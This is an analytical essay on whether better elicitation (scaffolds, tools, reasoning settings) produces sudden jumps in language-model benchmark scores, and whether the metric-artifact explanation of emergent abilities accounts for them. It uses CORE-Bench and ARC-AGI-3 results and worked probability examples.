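# Better elicitation as a source of sudden jumps in AI capability, and whether the metric-artifact explanation covers them

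## Two ways a model's score can rise: more scale and better elicitation

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which people use to answer questions, write code or carry out other tasks. Researchers track the abilities of these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score can rise because a developer trains a larger model, or because someone finds a better way to use an existing model without changing it. The second approach is usually called elicitation, and it sometimes produces large gains all at once.

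Google's 2022 language model PaLM improved on one benchmark through greater scale. The benchmark, Word in Context, tests whether a model grasps the meaning a word has in a particular sentence. OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than guessing on it, even in its largest version of 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Its developers suspected the model's architecture or its training objective, and proposed a different design. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) recounts that PaLM, which had the same general architecture, rose clearly above chance when Google went from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, with about ten times the training computation, so a different design was unnecessary.

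Better elicitation raised a score on CORE-Bench in December 2025. This benchmark tests whether an AI agent, a system that takes many actions in pursuit of a goal, can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that compares agents under the same conditions, had tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, the team's own control software, and reported a score of 42%. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model, without retraining, inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for programming work. It scored 78%, as the HAL team confirmed in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025).

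The better result also had the lower listed cost. HAL's tables for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code* list about $169 for the run with CORE-Agent and $87 for the run with Claude Code, though these figures do not account for savings from caching, according to HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page. With a third piece of control software, HAL's general-purpose agent, the same model scored 33%.

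### The terms

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, such as "oven" after "preheat the". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Scale is the size of a model's pretraining, which researchers measure in computation (floating-point operations, or FLOP), parameters, or data. These measures usually grow together, but not always. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, but used a similar amount of training computation.

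Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. A developer might train a general model further on radiological images so that it reads scans better. In reasoning-focused reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics exercises. Post-training changes the model's weights, the parameters that hold what it has learned, but normally takes far less computation than pretraining.

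Other methods don't change the weights. A scaffold is the software around a model that handles its prompts, tools, memory and sequence of steps. CORE-Agent and Claude Code are scaffolds. Some proper names use "harness", which means the same thing. Tool access lets the model call other programs, such as a calculator for long multiplication.

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube. A model that first wrote out candidates, rejecting a pencil and a candle, answered coffee bean. Longer reasoning uses more inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Developers can train models to reason at length, so chain of thought belongs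 partly to prompting and partly to post-training.

Elicitation is any method that gets more performance from a pretrained model without repeating pretraining, from a reworded prompt to months of reinforcement learning. The word suggests that the model already had the ability, but the definition doesn't assume this, and whether it is true is one of the main points of dispute. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model gets in a given test setup and the score it gets with the best known methods. For Opus 4.5 inside CORE-Agent, that gap was at least 36 percentage points.

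These distinctions matter more than they did a few years ago, because until recently most progress came from larger pretraining runs. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise said that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 was in post-training, and that a larger base model was still to come. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, reproduces his remarks.

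### Emergent abilities

The best-known debate about sudden gains in language models concerns scale. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, and conclude that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Their definition doesn't mention suddenness, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer, but they clearly consider it part of the idea. In the graphs they treat as typical, performance stays close to random until models reach some critical scale, then rises well above random.

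One of their cases is an arithmetic benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped sharply above chance at about 2×10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters). So the threshold depends on the model family and its training as well as on the task. It is also higher for harder sums, since GPT-3 managed four- and five-digit addition only at its full 175 billion parameters.

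The horizontal axis in these graphs always shows scale or a close proxy for it. Wei and colleagues plot performance against training computation and, in an appendix, against parameter count. One figure also uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a standard text, but perplexity closely tracked training computation for the models in that figure. Each point on a curve is therefore a different model.

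Wei and colleagues recognised that scale was not the only route to an ability. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion performed near chance on 14 tasks where PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion, possibly because of better training data. OpenAI's InstructGPT is closer to elicitation. After post-training on human feedback, a version with 1.3 billion parameters was preferred by human raters to much larger models. Wei and colleagues also describe prompting and fine-tuning methods that help only above a certain scale, so the two routes interact.

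Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that these sudden gains appear because the scoring rule turns a smooth improvement into a step. They claimed that, for a given task and model family, performance improves smoothly and predictably with scale when researchers score the same outputs with partial credit.

This metric-artifact explanation soon came to be seen as settling the matter. CSET reports that the science committee of the US House of Representatives took it to have debunked emergent abilities altogether. However, the explanation's evidence, like the claim it opposes, concerns how scores change with model scale, and its central test rescores fixed outputs. The CORE-Bench comparison used the same model in two scaffolds, and changing the scaffold changed the outputs. The explanation may still cover such a case, since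 CORE-Bench also has a scoring rule, but that would need a separate argument.

### "Unhobbling"

The popular name for such gains, "unhobbling", comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that obvious restrictions keep a trained model from using some of its abilities, and that lifting those restrictions leads to "step-changes in usefulness". He compares the old way of using language models to asking a person to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. A person with a scratchpad would do far better, and chain-of-thought prompting gave models a scratchpad. His other examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, scaffolds, tools, later rounds of post-training, and longer context, which lets a model take in more text at once.

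Aschenbrenner cites large gains from better elicitation. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software engineering tasks, and 14 to 23% when run inside an agent scaffold called Devin. On a set of agent tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%. It scored 20% with the post-training it had at release, and nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and scaffolding.

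These numbers are good evidence that elicitation can multiply a score, but weaker evidence that it does so in sudden jumps. The METR series has only three points, and the last combines several changes, so a long run of small improvements would look the same. "Usefulness" is also a different quantity from ability, because an assistant that almost finishes a job may be little more useful than one that cannot start it. Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling the hardest kind of progress to quantify and leaves it out of his main graph, which shows only the growth of base models.

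### Four things a jump might be

From here on, a jump means a rise in measured performance that is large relative to the preceding trend and comes with a single change of method or model. When the change is in elicitation, the jump might be any of four things, and the evidence below is assessed against these possibilities. CORE-Bench provides some evidence on each.

The gap between the two scaffolds might be a small gain that the scoring rule magnifies. To reproduce a paper, an agent has to set up the code, run it and answer the questions correctly, and a mistake anywhere can make it fail the whole task. Suppose a task had five independent steps. An agent that got each step right 84% of the time would complete 42% of the tasks, and one that got each right 95% of the time would complete 77%, which almost exactly matches the gap. The per-step rates are only illustrative, since HAL's scores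 count whole tasks. Even in this example, the underlying gain is not so small, because the error rate per step falls by more than two thirds. CSET also points out that the all-or-nothing score is often closer to what users care about than the smooth one, which is a reason not to dismiss it.

A jump might instead reveal a latent capability, one that the model's weights already support but that ordinary use or testing does not show. The Interconnects essay describes most post-training this way, comparing it to a Formula 1 team that starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then gains a lot of speed from aerodynamics and systems without replacing either. On CORE-Bench, a latent capability is the natural first guess because the weights were identical in both runs. It also fits one of the HAL team's hypotheses, that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may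 have hindered a stronger one.

Training may also add a new ability. The usual argument for this is that some fine-tuning datasets are very large. With OpenMathInstruct 2, for example, performance in mathematics kept improving with up to 14.3 million training examples. The Interconnects essay argues that reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts now does better, which would be strange if the model were learning mathematics from scratch. The essay accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but adds that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

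CORE-Bench shows that comparing scaffolds may not separate the effect of elicitation from the effect of training. Claude Opus 4.1, an earlier model, did almost ten points worse in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. The HAL team's other hypothesis is that the Claude 4.5 models are much better tuned to Claude Code. If so, changing the scaffold raised the score because of post-training done before either run. The team says it does not know which hypothesis is right, and both could be.

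Finally, what the test measures may have changed. If the model has a calculator, a multiplication test becomes a test of whether it calls the calculator and copies the result. A better scaffold can also open shortcuts, ways of getting the right answer without doing the work the test is meant to assess. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore treat shortcuts and the relative importance of model and scaffold as separate questions from accuracy in their later study of CORE-Bench.

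Changes in grading can also raise a score. After the run with Claude Code, the HAL team reviewed the failures by hand, accepted valid answers on eight tasks where the automatic grader had been too strict, and dropped a ninth task because a dataset it needed was no longer online. The score rose from 78% to 95% with the same model in the same scaffold. These faults had gone largely unnoticed when the best agents scored around 20%, because the agents rarely got far enough to run into them. The 42% for CORE-Agent predates the corrections, so the like-for-like comparison is with 78%. Comparing it with 95% would credit the scaffold with 17 points that came from the corrections.

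## The mathematics of jumps when scale is held fixed

On CORE-Bench, as on most arithmetic tests, a single mistake can make a model fail the whole task. Schaeffer and colleagues based their explanation of sudden gains on this kind of scoring. They applied the explanation to models of different sizes, but only part of its mathematics depends on size.

### How steady gains per step become a steep score

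Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and success at one step is independent of success at the others. If the scoring rule gives credit only when every step is right, the expected score is

S = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

If a five-step task counts only when every step is correct, a model that gets each step right independently with probability p = 0.5 scores 3%. The score is 17% at p = 0.7, 59% at 0.9 and 95% at 0.99. With credit for each correct step, the same models would score 50%, 70%, 90% and 99%. The models behave the same way under both rules, but all-or-nothing scoring makes the weakest look almost incapable.

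In the version by Schaeffer and colleagues, the steps are tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. They assume that a model's loss per token falls as a power law in its number of parameters, N:

loss = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative

Loss here means the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. So p = exp(−loss), which creeps towards 1 as N grows, and the exact-match score on an answer of n tokens is

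S = exp(−n × (N/c)^α)

This score stays near zero and then climbs steeply when plotted against N on a logarithmic axis. The climb starts later for longer answers, which fits the finding that GPT-3 needed more parameters for four- and five-digit sums than for three-digit ones. The power law is only an illustration, and any smooth fall in loss would work in its place. Independence is a stronger assumption. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that it is false but say the approximation still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

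The climb can look sharper still because test sets are small and there are few large models to plot. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a benchmark with 100 problems, so small models seem to lack the ability altogether. The GPT-3 family offered four sizes at the time, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next one down.

### Re-scoring the same answers

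Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having models in the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact-match accuracy, performance rose sharply with model size when the answers had four or five digits. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Performance now improved smoothly with size.

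On a larger set of test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as pⁿ predicts.

The rest of their evidence is broader but less direct. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact string match and a multiple-choice grade that counts only the model's top answer. The jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's stated probabilities. They also created a jump on purpose by training networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, but when they instead counted the images with an error below a cutoff, a sudden "ability" appeared.

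In the abstract, Schaeffer and colleagues limit the claim to "a particular task and model family" and to "fixed model outputs". A model family here is a series of similar models of different sizes. Within those limits the result is strong, because the two curves differ only in the scoring rule. They add that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they don't claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

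Schaeffer went further in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". That forecast depends on smooth improvement with model size, but a developer can change a scaffold without changing the model's size.

### Replies on the scale axis

Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that exact match is what people want from many tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. His point about prediction seems to me more important. A smooth metric would be very valuable if it let researchers forecast the score they care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it did. His team had found that loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed flat, but still could not use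 the loss to predict when accuracy would rise. Some tasks also had no smooth metric. For example, the loss on transliteration into the phonetic alphabet had a large kink.

In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a reason why such forecasts are hard. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump gets steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak accepts that many abrupt curves are of this kind. However, a long chain of reasoning requires every one of many subtasks to succeed, and people often don't know how to divide a task into subtasks before they have solved it. Without that division, there is no p to track. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University similarly objected in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*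 that the analysis doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when.

The choice of smooth metric is also open to dispute. Edit distance rewards answers that look like the correct one, which may not reflect better arithmetic. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that 2724 is one substitution away from 9724, the correct answer to 4237 + 5487, but is wrong by 7,000.

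Other evidence suggests that some transitions also appear under a smooth metric. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies, then tested whether the models could recall details such as a person's birth city. Recall was close to zero below a certain model size and rose quickly to more than 60% above it. The same pattern appeared in validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training, which has no all-or-nothing threshold.

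They also held model size at 70 million parameters and varied the share of biographies in the training text. Average recall was 0.8% at a share of 0.25, 7.3% at 0.30, 27.5% at 0.35 and 58.1% at 0.45. Longer training didn't remove the threshold. At a share of 0.2, recall stayed near zero even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. They argue that a model with limited capacity uses it where it reduces the total loss most, so it doesn't store rare facts until they become common enough or the model becomes large enough. The biographies are synthetic, and training was too expensive to repeat every experiment, though three repeats of the 70-million-parameter series gave consistent results.

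The evidence on the scale axis is therefore mixed. Berti and colleagues also describe Sun and Wang's (2025) analysis of thousands of publicly ranked models, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. These results fit the view in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) that metric choice or a mixture of tasks partly explains many reported jumps, and that some reflect real transitions.

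### Elicitation as a second variable

None of the algebra in S = pⁿ requires p to come from scale. If e stands for the elicitation method, then p depends on both:

S = p(N, e)ⁿ

Holding scale fixed means keeping N constant and changing e. For a small change in p, the change in the score is approximately

ΔS ≈ n × pⁿ⁻¹ × Δp

The multiplier n × pⁿ⁻¹ is the same whether a larger model or a better scaffold raised p. For a 20-step task it is 2.7 at p = 0.90 and 11.2 at p = 0.97. Below about p = 0.85 it is less than 1, so all-or-nothing scoring shrinks gains instead of magnifying them. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.70 with a scaffold would be a large improvement, but the 20-step score would rise only from about 0.0001% to 0.08%, which a benchmark of ordinary size would not show.

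This complicates comparisons between models, because the same scaffold could add the same amount to p in a weak model and a strong one, yet appear useless in one and transformative in the other.

Wei notes that small models do worse with chain-of-thought prompting than when they answer directly, while large models do much better. The formula gives one reason. Suppose a model can answer a problem directly 20% of the time, and that a written solution takes eight steps. Writing out the steps helps only if p⁸ is above 0.2, which requires an accuracy p on each step above roughly 0.82. A model with p = 0.70 would drop to 6%, and a model with p = 0.95 would reach 66%. So the effect of an elicitation method measured at one scale may change in size, or even reverse, at another.

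### Example: a scaffold that improves every step

The numbers in this example and the next are hypothetical. A model attempts tasks of 20 steps and gets each step right with probability 0.90. A new scaffold checks each step, catches 78% of the failures and gives the model one more attempt at those. The per-step probability becomes 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.78 × 0.90, or about 0.97. The model's weights haven't changed, but its success rate on whole tasks goes from 12% to 54%.

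The scoring rule magnified a real gain. With partial credit, the gain looks much smaller, since average credit per step rises by only 7 percentage points. But that figure understates the gain, because the expected number of mistakes per task falls from 2.0 to 0.6, a 70% cut that someone who has to find and repair them would notice.

If the developers had improved the checking gradually, they would have seen something like this:

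| Success per step | Expected mistakes per task | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 12% |
| 0.92 | 1.6 | 19% |
| 0.94 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 0.96 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 54% |

The curve steepens but has no break. Anyone who sees only the old scaffold and the finished new one would observe a jump from 12% to 54%.

### Example: a tool that supplies a missing step

Now suppose that 19 of the 20 steps succeed with probability 0.95, and the remaining step is impossible without a tool. The step might require data from a database that the model cannot query, for example. The score is the product of the step probabilities, so without the tool it is 0.95¹⁹ × 0 = 0. With the tool, the model completes the missing step with probability 0.9, and the score becomes 0.95¹⁹ × 0.9, or 34%.

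Average credit per step rises only from 0.90 to 0.95, less than in the scaffold example. The jump from 0 to 34% happened because one step went from impossible to mostly reliable, but someone who re-scored the results with partial credit alone might mistake it for an artifact of harsh scoring.

The logarithm of the probability of success gives the opposite impression, rising from minus infinity to about −1.1, an infinite improvement. Both metrics are smoother than all-or-nothing scoring, but they give completely different sizes for the gain. The infinite gain also depends on the starting probability being exactly zero. If the model could guess the missing data once in a thousand attempts, the starting value would be −7.9, and a benchmark of 100 tasks could hardly distinguish the two cases.

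If q is the probability that the model completes the missing step, the score is 0.38 × q, so a tool that slowly became more reliable would raise the score in proportion. All-or-nothing scoring produces steep curves when many steps improve together. Here only one step improves, so the magnification in pⁿ does not contribute to the jump.

The example also shows the error in assuming that every step is equally hard. Before the tool, average credit is 0.9025, which predicts a score of 0.9025²⁰, or 13%, but the actual score is zero. After the tool, the same calculation correctly predicts 34%. The product of unequal probabilities is never more than their average raised to the number of steps, so a prediction from the average can be too high until the bottleneck is removed.

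### What carries over from the published analysis

Schaeffer and colleagues plot scores only against model scale, so their analysis doesn't address jumps from better elicitation. Their arithmetic plots do include two sampling temperatures, which control how random the choice of each token is, but the horizontal axis is still model scale. The paper is therefore not evidence either way on whether gains from a new scaffold or from reinforcement learning are real.

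The mechanism carries over to elicitation because the multiplier is the same whatever causes p to rise, and the scaffold example shows this most clearly. But elicitation, unlike scale, can also change n. In the arithmetic tests, n was the length of the answer, which the task fixed. If a tool replaces 15 steps of a 20-step task with a single call, six steps remain, and the score rises from 12% to 53% even if p stays at 0.90. A smooth improvement in p can't explain that jump, since p is constant.

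The re-scoring test needs more adaptation because a new scaffold changes the answers themselves. A researcher has to keep the full records from before and after the change and apply the same partial-credit rule to both. It is best to choose the steps and the rule before looking at the results, since the tool example shows that the choice of rule can determine the conclusion.

The success rate at each step, among the attempts that reached it, is more informative than an average. The metric-artifact explanation accounts for most of the jump's size if every step improves a little and the product of the new rates matches the new score, but not if one step goes from near zero to reliable. With p = 0.90, only about 14 of every 100 attempts at a 20-step task reach the last step, so estimates for the late steps will be noisy unless there are many attempts. Barak's objection also applies, because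 a task such as reproducing a scientific paper has no agreed list of steps, and two scaffolds may take different routes through it.

Even when done perfectly, re-scoring two scaffolds under a gentler scoring rule can show how large the gain is but not whether it was gradual, because a straight line and a step fit two points equally well. Schaeffer and colleagues could test whether performance improved smoothly because they had a series of models.

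### Doses, and the word "abrupt"

Model size has intermediate values, so if the rise between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters looks sudden, someone can in principle train a model with 10 billion. A tool, however, is either available or not. Giving the model the tool on half the tasks would produce a score of 17% in the example above, but only by averaging 0% on half the tasks with 34% on the other half.

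To draw a curve, a researcher needs a dose, meaning a quantity of the technique that can take many values. For chain of thought, the dose can be the number of reasoning tokens. For reinforcement learning, it can be the number of training steps, which developers often plot against score. For a scaffold, engineering hours are a natural choice but work poorly in practice, because a half-written scaffold may not run at all.

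Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used the number of fine-tuning examples as a dose. They took copies of the OpenLLaMA models saved at different points during pretraining and fine-tuned them on benchmark tasks, including school mathematics problems. They measured scale by pretraining loss, L, so a lower L means a stronger model. Accuracy stayed near its floor in weak models and began to rise once L fell below some value E. Fine-tuning shifted that point towards weaker models, and more examples shifted it further. With D for the number of examples, they fitted

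score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, where E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

Here B is the floor, A is the slope, and k, a and C are constants estimated from the data. The formula is close to a measured version of p(N, e), since the score depends on both scale and elicitation. With L fixed, the score stays at the floor until the dose D is large enough for E(D) to exceed L, and then climbs. So the fitted formula implies a threshold followed by a gradual rise, even for a model whose scale never changes. The kink comes partly from the choice of formula, which Snell and colleagues picked to locate the start of the rise rather than to describe everything after it.

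By extrapolating from fine-tuned weak models towards very small amounts of data, they could also estimate when stronger models would start to succeed without fine-tuning, in some cases for models trained with up to four times as much computation. At least on their benchmarks, elicitation could therefore be used to anticipate a rise with scale. They still saw emergence on the benchmarks MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they scored the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

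"Abrupt" describes how fast a score rises relative to something else. Without a dose, a change of scaffold gives a difference between two scores but no slope, so it can't be called abrupt. If Gu and colleagues had tested only biography shares of 0.25 and 0.45, they would have reported recall of about 1% and 58% and missed the values in between. Their dose was a change to pretraining data, not elicitation, but the same problem affects any comparison of two setups.

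Finding a dose doesn't settle the matter either, because the shape of the curve depends on the dose's units. Wei defends logarithmic axes for model size because developers scale models up by multiples. Reasoning tokens may deserve the same treatment, but no convention exists for engineering hours, and a rise that looks steep per hour may look gentle per doubling of hours. Calendar time is the only axis that all techniques share, but on it a year of small improvements to a scaffold can still look like a jump if the team publishes only the final score.

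## One model on one test with two scaffolds: the ARC-AGI-3 results

Two scaffolds are easiest to compare when the model, tasks and scoring rule stay the same and another test setting varies by degrees. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general reasoning, ran nearly this kind of comparison on its benchmark ARC-AGI-3. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Astra's best score was 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in the other. The gap should be interpreted with some care because the benchmark's scoring formula is steep.

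### The games and their score

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 turn-based games that players meet for the first time, without instructions. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. The player must work out what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to get there. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge from elsewhere would help as little as possible. Each game has at least six levels, played in a fixed order. The foundation has made 25 of the games public, tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, and reserves the other 55 for a competition.

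The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). It compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a person takes, and reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. For level l, let h be the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level, and let a be the model's number of actions. The level score is

Sₗ = min(1.15, (hₗ/aₗ)²)

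An unfinished level scores zero. If a game has n levels and the model completes the first k, the game score is the smaller of two quantities:

- the weighted share of levels completed, (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)
- the weighted average of the level scores, (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The benchmark score is the average over all games. The paper's printed formula puts the 1.15 cap inside the square, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. *VISTA* (2026), a study of a visual scaffold for the same games, used the official scorer and puts the cap outside the square, as in the formula above.

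The formula squares efficiency, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level rather than 50%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level, so a completed level earns at least 4%.

The score is also nonlinear in reliability, because a model that fails a level never reaches the later ones, which carry the most weight. *Schema* (2026), which tested an agent that writes programs to model each game, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven per game. Suppose a model has the same probability of completing each level of a seven-level game and always matches the human baseline for number of actions. Its expected score is 7% if that probability is 0.5, 21% at 0.7, 60% at 0.9 and 95% at 0.99. This is a less extreme version of the all-or-nothing product pⁿ, because the early levels earn some credit. If the model needed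 twice as many actions as the human baseline, each of those scores would fall to a quarter.

People don't score 100% either. ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, by which it means that at least two testers finished each one. In the data behind ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, testers finished 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, and OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%.

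### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before Astra, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. This surprised its developers, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to ARC Prize's official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

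OpenAI replaced both features with settings from its own API. One kept the model's private reasoning between actions, and the other, compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The model's weights, the games and the scoring rule stayed the same.

The drop in tokens is the most informative part of the result. Many elicitation methods improve answers by using more inference compute, but here the score nearly tripled while the model generated far fewer tokens.

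The tripling could overstate the gain because the scoring formula squares efficiency. If Sol had completed the same levels as before with 41% fewer actions, its score would have risen by the same amount. But at least some of the gain came from completing more levels. OpenAI describes a six-level game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official scaffold, and Sol completed all six with the new settings. A model that finishes only the first level of that game can score at most about 5% (1/21) on it, however efficiently it plays.

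OpenAI reports one score for the two settings together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The company also ran the test on its own model, and the post ends by recommending its own interface to developers. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and summarised histories, so some of the gain may come from a match between the scaffold and that training rather than the scaffold alone, as with Claude Code and the Claude models on CORE-Bench.

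OpenAI's 38.3% also doesn't show that Sol was better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared it with Opus 5's 30.2%. Opus 5 earned its score on the semi-private games in the official scaffold. ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public ones as harder. Sol's scores in the official scaffold, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, are consistent with the paper's description.

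### GPT-6 Astra: scaffold by reasoning effort

ARC Prize then ran a larger comparison itself, which removes the worry about OpenAI testing its own product. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for two scaffolds. The Standard harness is a minimal setup, the same for every provider, that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for managing context, which for Astra are the two that OpenAI had tested in July, retained reasoning and compaction. The scores below are for the semi-private games.

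| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

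The Provider Adapter raised Astra's score at every setting, by 36 points at max effort and about 80 at low effort. It also cut the cost at every setting, roughly halving the total.

Unlike a change of scaffold, reasoning effort can be raised in steps. In the Standard harness, the score rose by 21 points from low to medium effort, 16 from medium to high, and 8 over the last two settings together. The score climbed steadily with diminishing returns and showed no threshold. The exact shape of the curve means little, though, because the settings are labels rather than amounts of computation.

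The "none" setting breaks the pattern, since Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so chance could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The gap is 18 points, and if results on the 55 games are independent, the standard error of the difference is at most about 8 points. One possible reason for the gap is that a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness lets it keep, while a model at low effort thinks in private and then loses the result. Anyone with the full records could check this by comparing the length and content of Astra's notes at the two settings.

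The same row complicates OpenAI's account of its July experiment. With reasoning effort at "none" there should be little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the Provider Adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain presumably came from how the adapter handles the history of the game. Retained reasoning may still have mattered for Sol, a weaker model run at max effort, but the result suggests that the two settings should be tested separately.

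### The ceiling

With the Provider Adapter, all six scores lie between 96.7% and 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at max effort in the Standard harness by 34 points, and concludes that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning. That is a fair description of the scores for this model on these games. But these scores don't show that reasoning effort stops mattering once a model has a good scaffold, because Astra already scores 96.7% in the adapter without reasoning, which leaves only 3.3 points for reasoning to add.

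The costs suggest that effort still helped. With the adapter, each increase in effort made the run cheaper, from $23,457 at none to $17,332 at max, even though the score barely changed. The score differences, such as 98.4% at medium and 99.9% at high, are small enough to be due to chance.

The cap on each level has a similar effect. On average, Astra at max effort in the adapter used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. A level score reaches its maximum of 1.15 when a model uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so most of that advantage does not raise the score. *VISTA* therefore reports total actions alongside RHAE to separate runs with the same score.

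A newer model therefore has almost no room to improve on the adapter's score. thezvi's *AI #197* calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, and any progress by its successors on these games would have to show in the Standard harness, in action counts or in cost.

### Re-scoring the gain

Re-scoring suits ARC-AGI-3 better than CORE-Bench because the ARC-AGI-3 games are already divided into levels. Ideally, we would know for each scaffold how often Astra completed each level it reached and how many actions it took. ARC Prize has published summaries of some of this data.

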